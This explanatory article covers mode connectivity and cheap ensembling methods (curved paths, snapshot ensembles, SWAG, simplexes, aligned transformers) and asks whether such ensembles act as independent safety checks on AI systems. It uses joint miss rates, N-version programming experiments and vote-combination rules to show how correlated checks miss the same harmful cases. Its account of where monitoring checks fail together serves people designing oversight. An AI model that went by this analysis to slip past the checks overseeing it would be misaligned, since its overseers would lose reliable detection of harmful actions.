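# Ensembles from connected low-loss regions as independent safety checks

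## What is a connected low-loss region, and how are ensembles drawn from it?

A neural network uses a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. At each step of training, an algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved at any moment is a checkpoint. Networks have millions or billions of weights, and many very different settings of them give almost the same low loss. A low-loss region is a connected set of such settings, meaning that the weights can change gradually from any one setting to any other while the loss stays low throughout.

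Connected low-loss regions matter for AI safety mainly because drawing extra models from one takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train each from scratch. Suppose a team wants several checks on an AI system, so that if one misses a harmful case, another may still catch it. A check is a model or procedure that inspects the system's input, output or action and either flags it or lets it pass. If the team has enough compute to train only one model, it can draw more from the low-loss region that model sits in. Together the models form an ensemble, whose outputs the team combines by averaging them or by acting on any single flag. Whether five models drawn this way are worth anything like five checks depends on whether they miss the same cases, which depends partly on how the team drew them.

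Researchers developed most methods for drawing ensembles from these regions between 2017 and 2021. They worked on image classifiers, mainly using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the findings about the underlying geometry to language models.

### Straight lines, curves and basins

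A network with n weights corresponds to a single point in a space of n dimensions, and the loss is like the height of the ground at that point. Train the same design twice from different random starting weights and the two runs end at points that are far apart. The simplest route between them is a straight line, on which every network is a weighted average of the two endpoints. To say how good that route is, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use the loss barrier. For endpoints w₁ and w₂ and loss L, it is the largest value, over all λ between 0 and 1, of

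L(λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂) − [λL(w₁) + (1 − λ)L(w₂)]

The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between their weights exceeds what one would expect from the endpoints alone. If the endpoints have similar loss and the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly connected. A basin is a set of networks in which every pair is linearly connected.

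Mode connectivity ("mode" is the field's word for a well-trained solution) is a weaker property, which requires only that some path of low loss, straight or curved, joins the two networks. One low-loss region can therefore contain many basins. An ensemble whose members all come from one region is a connected ensemble, and it matters whether straight low-loss paths join its members or only curved ones do.

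### Finding a path with one bend

*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard procedure for finding a curved path. Draxler and colleagues independently found such curves the same year by a different method. The single-bend version of the standard procedure works as follows.

1. Train two networks from different random starting weights. Call the results w₁ and w₂, and leave them fixed from here on.
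2. Create a third set of weights, θ, at the midpoint of the line between them. This is the bend.
3. Draw a random number t between 0 and 1 and compute the point φ(t) on the two-segment path that runs from w₁ to θ to w₂.
4. Treat φ(t) as an ordinary network, run a batch of training examples through it, and measure the loss.
5. Take a gradient step on θ alone, so as to lower that loss. Then draw a new t and repeat until the loss stops falling.

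The formula for the path is

φ(t) = 2[tθ + (0.5 − t)w₁] for 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.5

φ(t) = 2[(t − 0.5)w₂ + (1 − t)θ] for 0.5 ≤ t ≤ 1

This gives w₁ at t = 0, the bend θ at t = 0.5, and w₂ at t = 1. Near the ends θ has a small coefficient, so draws there hardly change it, while a draw at the middle has its full effect on θ. Over many draws, the steps lower the average loss along the whole path. An epoch usually takes less than one and a half times the compute of an ordinary training epoch.

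For a 164-layer ResNet (a common design for image classifiers) on CIFAR-100, both training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the bent path. Error rose much higher along straight lines between endpoints. For VGG-16, an older image classifier, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% in the middle of the line, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. For two ResNet variants, the worst errors along the line were 80% and 66%. More than one good path can connect the same endpoints. Two runs with the same VGG-16 endpoints put their bends 29.6 units apart in weight space, while the endpoints were 50 units apart.

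Networks along the path make different predictions. A low-loss path can also connect networks that compute the same function, because in many designs, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by ten and dividing the outgoing ones by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged. Garipov and colleagues tested whether their path was of this kind by averaging the predictions of the network at t = 0 with those of the network at each other point. The pair's error began to fall at about t = 0.1, and from t = 0.4 onward it was as low as the error from averaging the two endpoints. Averaging copies of one function would not have reduced the error.

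In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) question whether the 2018 work connected independently trained networks. They found that the training script released with that work sets the random seed to 1 unless the user changes it, so running it twice, as the method requires, produces two networks with identical starting weights. They trained such a pair and compared the networks layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated networks. The layers scored between 0.45 and 0.98. When they gave one network a new seed and ran the path procedure again, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15. For comparison, they put the loss of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at about 2.3 before training and 0.01 after it.

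This objection is serious for the released code but weaker for the paper. The released script uses PyTorch, whereas the curve experiments ran in TensorFlow, according to the paper's supplement, and nobody has shown which seeds those runs used. The 90% error on the straight line shows that the endpoints lay in different basins, but networks with the same starting weights can also end up in different basins, so the error does not settle the objection.

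The existence of paths between separately trained networks does not depend on this dispute, because Tian and colleagues found such paths with a different method. Their algorithm moves one network a short way toward the other, a few layers at a time. It then rescales those layers, since averaging unrelated weights shrinks their spread, and trains briefly until the loss is low again. Repeating this thousands of times produces a path with thousands of small bends. They tested at least ten pairs of networks for each of three image-classifier designs, and training loss stayed below 0.1 along every path. Building an ensemble this way can be slow, as one path for an 18-layer ResNet took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. In that same case, the loss on unseen test images rose along the path while the training loss stayed low, so a point in the low-loss region can still be a worse classifier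 than either endpoint.

### Getting several models from one training run

The earliest of the cheap methods predates the work on paths. In a snapshot ensemble, the members are checkpoints from several points of one run. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, obtained them by manipulating the learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each step. Normally it starts high and only comes down. They instead divided T training steps into M equal cycles, and within each cycle the learning rate falls from a high value α₀ almost to zero along a cosine curve:

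α(t) = (α₀/2) · [cos(π · mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉) / ⌈T/M⌉) + 1]

Here t counts training steps, and the "mod" term restarts the count each cycle. As the learning rate falls, the network settles into a low point of the loss, and the algorithm saves a snapshot. The rate then jumps back to α₀, which pushes the network out of that low point so that it can settle into another. On the CIFAR datasets, each cycle lasted 40 or 50 epochs, and each run had five or six cycles. At test time, the ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of the last m snapshots, since later ones tend to be better.

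With a 100-layer DenseNet, the snapshot ensemble had an error of 17.4% on CIFAR-100, against 19.3% for a single network with the same training budget. Huang and colleagues also tried resetting the weights to fresh random values at the start of every cycle, which gives six separately started networks, each with a sixth of the usual training. That ensemble had an error of 18.4% on CIFAR-100, still better than the single network. On CIFAR-10, though, its error was 4.5%, against 3.7% for the single network and 3.4% for the snapshot ensemble. A team with money for only one run can therefore split the training among separate starts, but the individual networks will be weaker.

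Fast geometric ensembling, which Garipov and colleagues proposed along with their path procedure, resembles snapshot ensembling but takes much smaller steps. They reasoned that if useful variety begins a short distance along a path, the network does not need to move far. Training runs on a normal schedule for about 80% of the budget. The learning rate then goes linearly down and up again in cycles of only 2 to 4 epochs, and the algorithm saves a checkpoint each time the rate reaches its lowest point. For their ResNets, the rate varied between 0.05 and 0.0005. Consecutive checkpoints were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshot ensembles of the same network.

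Shorter cycles produce more ensemble members, and VGG-16 yielded 22 within the training time of a single network. On CIFAR-100, that ensemble had 25.7% error, compared with 26.4% for a snapshot ensemble and 27.4% for a single VGG-16. The method also works on pretrained networks. With only five extra epochs, a pretrained 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, yielded a four-member ensemble that reduced the error slightly, from 23.87% to 23.31%.

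Neither algorithm tests whether the saved checkpoints are connected. Each burst of high learning rate raises the error before it falls again, so the route taken in training is not itself a low-loss path. Linear connectivity is likely between members of a fast geometric ensemble, because they share four fifths of their training and lie close together, but it is more doubtful for snapshots 40 units apart. A team can check this by measuring the loss at a few points on the line between each pair.

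SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the list of checkpoints with a probability distribution. It continues training from a good solution at a fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving, and tracks their average and how they vary around it. These define a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, centred on the average weights. Each random draw from it is a complete new network, and any number can be drawn.

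The reasoning behind SWAG is Bayesian. The training data do not single out one correct setting of the weights, so a careful prediction should average over all plausible settings, weighted by how plausible they are. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network, so SWAG uses the Gaussian to approximate the plausible settings near one solution, but not those near other solutions. MultiSWAG, a later extension, fits a Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks, which again requires training every network.

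### Low-loss simplexes

A low-loss region can have more dimensions than a path, which has only one. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, began by applying SWAG to the bend θ of a path instead of to a whole network. Each draw of θ gave a different path between the same two endpoints, and all the sampled paths stayed at low loss. This suggested that low-loss networks fill a volume, which they then mapped with simplexes. A simplex is the simplest solid figure in a given number of dimensions: a line segment in one, a triangle in two, a tetrahedron in three.

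To build one, the algorithm starts from a trained network as the first corner and adds corners one at a time. It trains each new corner to minimise

(1/H) · Σ L(φₕ) − λ · log V

where the φₕ are H networks drawn at random from inside the simplex (H was 5), V is the volume of the simplex, and λ sets how much volume counts. The first term keeps the interior at low loss. Without the second, a new corner could sit almost on top of an old one and every network in the simplex would be nearly the same. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 the original training took 200 epochs and each further corner took 10. To make a prediction, one draws some number of networks from the simplex, 25 in these experiments, and averages their outputs. Networks that use batch normalisation, a common device that rescales signals between layers, also need a partial pass over training data for every draw, because the stored averages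 from training no longer fit. The same holds for points on a path.

The same loss can also connect separately trained solutions. The algorithm builds one simplex on each solution and makes the simplexes share their other corners, so that they form a single connected figure. Benton and colleagues used this method to estimate how many dimensions the low-loss region has. They took two trained VGG-16 networks and kept adding shared corners. At the eleventh, the volume fell from a peak of around 10⁵ to about 10⁻⁴, which meant that the new corner lay in directions the figure already covered. The region therefore has at least 10 dimensions. This bound is for one architecture on one dataset, and it depends on what the search could find. As a check, they drew 25 networks from each figure, and all had more than 98% accuracy on the training set.

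Benton and colleagues report that their ensembles beat deep ensembles, which combine networks trained separately from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble of three VGG-16 networks had an error of about 6.2%, and growing a simplex, here a triangle, from each network reduced it to about 5.7%. The better ensemble therefore still included three separately trained networks, along with the regions around them. This comparison shows that simplexes can improve on separate training alone, but not that a simplex grown from a single training run can replace it.

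### Sampling near one solution, and sampling between two

People often use "ensembling along a low-loss path" to refer to two quite different kinds of method. Local sampling starts with one trained network and collects others around it. Fast geometric ensembling, SWAG and growing a simplex from a single solution all work this way. Path sampling starts with two separately trained networks and collects others from the path between them.

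The sampling methods differ in how much compute they need. Path sampling requires two full training runs and then training the path itself, so a team with enough compute for only one run can't use it. A team with two trained networks can already use both, so the path is worth training only if networks from the middle of it improve on the two endpoints.

The straight segment between any two points of a simplex stays inside the simplex, so if the whole simplex has low loss, all its networks belong to one basin. Networks on a bent path between separately trained endpoints may lie in different basins, and the endpoints generally do.

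Confusion usually starts with fast geometric ensembling, because the experiment that motivated it studied a path between two solutions, which the algorithm never visits. In that experiment, combining one endpoint with a network well along the path worked as well as combining the two endpoints. The algorithm instead stays near one solution, and its members disagree with one another less often than separately trained networks do. The experiment's result is therefore not evidence about networks sampled around a single solution. The argument over the seed in the released script concerns the same distinction, because if the starting weights are identical, an experiment that seems to join two separate solutions may be exploring the neighbourhood of only one.

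### Newer architectures and language models

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, name two circumstances in which a straight line is enough to connect two networks at low loss. Either the networks shared an early stretch of training, or someone has aligned their weights. Alignment uses the fact that a network's neurons have no natural order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes. Two networks can therefore look far apart largely because their neurons are in different orders.

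Transformers, the design behind current language models, allow other such changes besides reordering. For example, they pass information from layer to layer through a shared channel, and rotating that channel's coordinates need not affect any output. Theus and colleagues searched for the combination of reorderings and rotations that gave the lowest loss on the line between two networks. For small image transformers on both CIFAR sets, the barrier dropped to zero. For two small GPT-2-style language models, it fell from 4.35 to 0.41, while reordering alone left it at 1.58.

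In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) transformed both networks instead of fitting one to the other, and applied the method to public checkpoints of much larger models. They reported the following barriers for Pythia, a family of openly released language models.

| Pythia model size (weights) | No alignment | Method of Theus and colleagues | Method of Li and Shen |
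|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 0.23 is small but not negligible, since it multiplies perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by about 1.26. The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion weights but was markedly higher for OLMo-7B, another open model of about the same size, so size alone does not determine the barrier's height.

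Adding a bend also lowers the barrier between aligned networks. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, combined the alignment of Theus and colleagues with the one-bend path of 2018, using language models of about 30 million weights on five text collections. The barriers ran from 0.18 to 0.45 on the aligned straight line and from 0.01 to 0.06 with the bend. This lends some support to the 2018 procedure, at least for networks that have first been aligned. The paper also shows that connectivity can fail. For a very narrow two-layer network, Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset on which solutions from two different optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) have no zero-loss path between them, and every path reaches a loss of at least one half. In their language-model experiments, the same two optimizers did give connected solutions.

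Later work has studied other designs. Yao and colleagues found low-loss paths, without any alignment, between two separately trained diffusion image generators and between two small models that match images with captions. Moving all the layers at once failed, so they moved them in an order suited to each design. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) covers transformers in which a layer has several parallel sub-networks and only some of them handle a given input. Linear connectivity held after alignment in every configuration tested. Those models began as pretrained transformers with some layers replaced, so the result is less relevant to networks that share no training.

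Alignment does not change any output of either network. If two language models have a barrier of 4.60 between them before alignment and 0.23 after it, the cases that both models miss are the same before and after. Distance in weight space, or the lack of a straight low-loss path, is therefore poor evidence that two models will fail separately, and a straight low-loss path after alignment is equally poor evidence that they will fail together.

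None of this newer work makes a second training run cheaper, because every path in it joins models that someone has already trained. It could help a team that downloads its models, but Li and Shen's method mainly suits models with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenizers, which in practice usually means models from one family.

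## When do two checks count as independent?

Two checks are independent when a miss by one leaves the chance of a miss by the other unchanged. Suppose each check misses 5% of harmful cases. If they are independent, both miss 0.25% of harmful cases (5% of 5%). The usual argument for adding a second check relies on this multiplication. But if the checks are not independent, they could both miss the same 5% of cases, which is twenty times as many.

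### The joint miss rate of two checks

Let E₁ equal 1 when the first check misses a harmful case and 0 when it catches the case, and define E₂ likewise for the second check. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over all harmful cases are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both checks miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, J.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is J − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, r. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives

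J = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of language models that judge the same claims. The first term is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second is the increase due to correlation. If each check misses 5% of harmful cases and the correlation is 0.3, the terms are 0.25% and 1.425%, so both checks miss about 1.7% of harmful cases, nearly seven times the rate under independence.

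A correlation of 0.3 between two checks' misses matters more as misses become rarer. If both checks have miss rate p and their misses have correlation r, the chance that the second misses a case the first has missed is p + r(1 − p). With r = 0.3, that chance is 33.5% at a miss rate of 5% and still 30.7% at a miss rate of 1%. Cutting both miss rates from 5% to 1% therefore makes joint misses only about five times rarer, whereas they would be 25 times rarer if the checks were independent.

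The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, since every joint miss is also a miss by the better check. Gorbett and colleagues point out that for miss rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% under independence and could be as high as 5%. At 5%, the weaker check adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.69, because two checks with different miss rates cannot have a correlation of 1. The same correlation can therefore mean complete overlap for one pair and partial overlap for another. Even two checks that each miss 5% and never miss together have a correlation of only about −0.05.

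All these quantities refer to harmful cases only. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studies checks on AI agents' actions and measures misses on actions that the checks should block and false alarms on actions they should allow. If any one check can block an action, a harmful action gets through only when every check misses it, but a single check is enough to cause a false alarm. A correlation computed over harmful and harmless cases together mixes these two kinds of error.

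The direct way to measure J is to run both checks on known harmful cases and count the joint misses. If J is small, this takes many cases. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), 99% confidence that a software system fails at most once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and at most once in 10,000 requires about 46,000. The same numbers apply to joint misses by a pair of checks. For the far lower failure rates that life-critical software needs, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence.

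### When some cases are hard for every check

The theory of why separate checks fail together comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on the output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that these versions do not necessarily fail independently, even if the teams never spoke to one another.

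Their model applies directly to checks. Consider all the checks a procedure could produce, such as every network a training recipe could yield from different random starts. For each harmful case x, let the difficulty θ(x) be the share of those checks that miss it. If we draw n checks at random, each without regard to the others, they all miss x with probability θ(x)ⁿ, so the joint miss rate over all harmful cases is the mean of θⁿ.

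If θ is the chance that a check misses a given case, two checks both miss at a rate equal to the mean of θ². This is the square of the mean, which is the joint miss rate under independence, plus the variance of θ. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult. So when some cases are harder than others, even checks that were kept from influencing one another will miss together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues explain that seeing one version fail is evidence that the case is hard, which raises the chance that the other fails too.

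Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another a 60% chance. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither toss affects the other.

The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose every check misses the same 4% of harmful cases, and each independently misses a random 1% of the rest. A single check then misses 4.96% of cases. Cubing this predicts that three independent checks would all miss 0.012%. The actual rate is 0.04 × 1³ + 0.96 × 0.01³, or just over 4%. The second and third checks catch nearly all the random misses but none of the shared ones, so adding more checks of this kind would not bring the rate below 4%.

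Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could capture how a group of programs fails together. For example, in one population of checks, about 15% of harmful cases each get past a third of the checks, and the rest get past none. In another, 1.6% of cases get past every check, and each of the others gets past 3.5% of the checks. Both populations have a miss rate of 5% and an error correlation of 0.3, so no measurement on pairs of checks would distinguish them.

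| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, 15% of cases moderately hard | Missed by all, 1.6% of cases fool every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.56% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.06% | 1.6% |

The model closely fits some connected ensembles. Networks drawn from a SWAG Gaussian or from the inside of a simplex are random draws from a population, the networks around one trained solution. If every network in that population misses a case, the case has difficulty 1 within the population, and drawing more networks will not catch it.

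Under this model, if individual miss rates are the same, two networks sampled around one trained network have at least as many joint misses, on average, as two members of a deep ensemble, which are trained separately. Let θ_w(x) be the share of networks around a trained network w that miss case x. Two networks drawn from around the same w both miss x with probability θ_w(x)², so their average probability over many training runs is the mean of θ_w(x)². If the two networks are drawn from around separately trained networks, the average probability is the square of the mean of θ_w(x), which is never larger than the mean of the squares.

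The benefit of using networks from separate training runs depends on whether those runs miss different cases. Suppose all the networks around any one run's solution miss the same 5% of cases. If those cases are random and independent for each run, two networks from one run have a joint miss rate of 5%, and two from separate runs have a joint miss rate of 0.25%. If every run misses the same cases, both rates are 5%, so the extra training doesn't help.

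### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

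In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

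About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred at both universities. One shared fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle measured at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 were among the 231. For this fault, the pair's joint failure rate therefore equaled the better program's failure rate, which is the upper limit. Sharing a fault does not always make programs fail together this often. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, but this mistake caused joint failures on only eight inputs.

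The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students. They called the programs a casual classroom exercise, too small to allow much diversity, written without proper development methods and poorly tested. They also said their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that reported a failure rate. The students who wrote the programs had tested them before the 200 acceptance tests.

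The UCLA group's results differed, but the group had counted identical faults and never tested statistically whether failures coincided. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's short one did. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on that point. It leaves open whether a stricter method would reduce the correlation, since neither side had data on that. Knight and Leveson had also limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

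Redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are not independent. In the comparison that Knight and Leveson published with their reply, groups of three programs voting by majority failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, against 0.07% for single programs. Based on the failure counts of the 27 programs, groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs if their failures had been independent. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, but the rate was still nearly 40 times what independence would have predicted.

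Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them. Majority voting in groups of three reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst groups still failed 419 times because two or more members shared mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a less favourable result on 224 programming problems. Voting achieved less than half the gain that independence would give, and no group of models beat the best single model.

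### Using different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from one population and so have the same pattern of difficulty. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the programs come from different methods, each with its own pattern. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), the joint miss rate of one check of each kind is

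J = mean(θ_A) · mean(θ_B) + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then misses fewer cases than independent checks would.

Suppose A-type checks miss 9% of one half of the harmful cases and 1% of the other half, and B-type checks do the reverse. Each check then misses 5% of harmful cases overall. Two A-type checks have a joint miss rate of 0.41%, while a mixed pair has one of 0.09%, well below the 0.25% expected if the two checks were independent.

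Such a negative covariance is not guaranteed. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with planted errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived. A weaker but more useful conclusion is that, even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair is better than a pair from one method if the methods are equally good and tend to fail on different cases. The same reasoning favours spreading checks evenly across methods. With five checks and three equally good methods, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1.

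Using a different method for the second check can still raise the joint miss rate if that method misses more cases. For example, if the A-type check above is paired with one that misses 20% of cases, independently of A, the joint miss rate is 1%, more than twice that of two correlated A-type checks.

Drawing more members and changing the method are separate ways to improve an ensemble from a low-loss region. Every member of an ordinary connected ensemble has the same architecture and training data, so the same inputs tend to be difficult for all of them, and drawing more members samples that pattern more thoroughly. A check that works in another way has a different pattern of difficult inputs, and in the extreme case it is so simple that it may have no faults at all.

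### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise correlation in an ensemble as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of members and r the average error correlation between pairs. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and answers a question about averages. If n errors each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their mean is (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The mean of m independent errors has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives n_eff.

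For five checks with a correlation of 0.3, n_eff is 2.3. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, or 3.3, so averaging even a very large number of such checks reduces variance only about as much as averaging three or four independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language model judges and obtained an n_eff of 2.18. The formula gives the exact ratio of variances for the members' raw errors only if all members have the same error variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes.

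The formula depends only on the correlation between pairs, so it cannot determine how often all the members miss together. Both populations in the table above have an n_eff of 2.3 for five checks, but the five miss 0.06% of harmful cases together in one and 1.6% in the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that ten model judges are worth 3.5 independent ones, which is sound for the average vote. It then concludes that a unanimous vote of all ten also carries 3.5 judges' worth of evidence. This doesn't follow, because the value of a unanimous vote depends on how often all ten are wrong together, and the pairwise correlations don't determine that.

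Yang proposes a count that starts from the joint miss rate itself. If J is the rate at which all the checks miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

n_mult = ln J / ln g

This is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate g, that would together miss as often as the real ones do. It equals n when the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates. For the five checks in the table, it is 2.5 if difficulty is spread over many moderately hard cases and 1.4 if every check misses the same few cases. Five checks with identical misses score 1. Unequal miss rates raise the minimum possible score, so Yang reports that minimum beside each result.

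### Four ways to combine the checks

Whether a joint error matters depends on how the team combines the members' answers.

| Rule | A harmful case gets through when | A harmless case causes trouble when |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can raise an alarm | every member misses it | one member flags it |
| Majority vote | more than half miss it | more than half flag it |
| Averaging | the mean score stays below the threshold | the mean score rises above it |
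| Disagreement as a warning | all members give the same wrong answer | the members differ |

Letting any member raise an alarm gives the greatest protection against misses, since one working check is enough, but it can also increase false alarms. Five checks that each flag 2% of harmless cases will together flag 9.6% if those errors are independent, but only 2% if they all flag the same cases. Correlation therefore reduces false alarms, but it also makes the checks more likely to miss the same harmful cases. A team that can tolerate only a fixed number of false alarms has to make each check less sensitive as it adds more, which raises the individual miss rates and offsets part of the gain.

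Majority voting reduces false alarms but fails on any case that fools most of the members. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding voters can then increase the miss rate. Suppose one harmful case in twelve is hard, so that each check has a 60% chance of missing it, and no check misses the rest. A single check misses 5% of harmful cases. A majority of five misses 5.7%, because on a hard case the majority is more likely to be wrong than one member is. If any of the same five can raise an alarm, the miss rate falls to 0.65%. Using different methods also helps less reliably under majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that a two-out-of-three vote can perform worse when the programs are written by three different methods than when they are all written by one, even if the methods are equally good on average.

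Averaging takes each check's confidence into account. Suppose five checks score a case for harm and the threshold is 0.5. If one scores it 0.95 and the others 0.1, the mean is 0.27 and the case passes, though the first rule would have stopped it. If one scores it 0.9 and the others 0.45, the mean is 0.54 and the average flags a case that a majority would pass. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but it doesn't remove an error that all the checks share, however many there are.

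Most methods for drawing ensembles from low-loss regions average their members' predictions, and their published gains come from that averaging. Snapshot ensembles, for example, beat single networks because some of their members' errors cancel. Before relying on the members as independent checks, a team would need to know how often all of them got the same photograph wrong, and the published error rates don't show this.

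The fourth rule treats disagreement as a sign of an error, without deciding which member is right. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, a difference between two programs turned the signals red. Such a rule needs a safe fallback and cannot detect an error that all the members share, but it does catch cases where every member is wrong in a different way.

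If each member of the ensemble can only flag or pass a case, a split vote includes at least one flag. Acting on both split votes and unanimous flags therefore catches the same harmful cases as acting whenever any member flags. Separating the two groups lets the team respond to them differently. For example, it could send split votes to human review and automatically block cases that every member flags.

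### Why disagreement is poor evidence of safety

It is tempting to measure how often the members disagree and to take a high rate as proof that they fail separately. On harmful cases, the disagreement rate of two checks is

D = p₁ + p₂ − 2J

so it rises when joint misses fall, but it also rises when the checks get worse. Two independent checks with miss rates of 5% disagree on 9.5% of harmful cases and jointly miss 0.25%. Two checks with miss rates of 20% and a joint miss rate of 10% disagree on 20% of harmful cases. The second pair disagrees twice as often and lets forty times as many harmful cases through.

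Once the checks are deployed, nobody knows which cases are harmful, so a team can measure only how often the checks disagree across all cases. If one case in a thousand is harmful, almost all of that disagreement is over harmless cases. Two checks could disagree on 3% of all cases and still miss exactly the same harmful ones.

Estimating J therefore requires labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that one cannot work out from unlabelled verdicts alone how often two models make the same self-consistent mistake, because agreement on a falsehood looks just like agreement on the truth. Their method can still detect some shared errors without labels by presenting both models with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made an error together. This gives a minimum for the rate of shared errors, but the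 minimum can be zero even when two models share many errors, if neither model contradicts itself.

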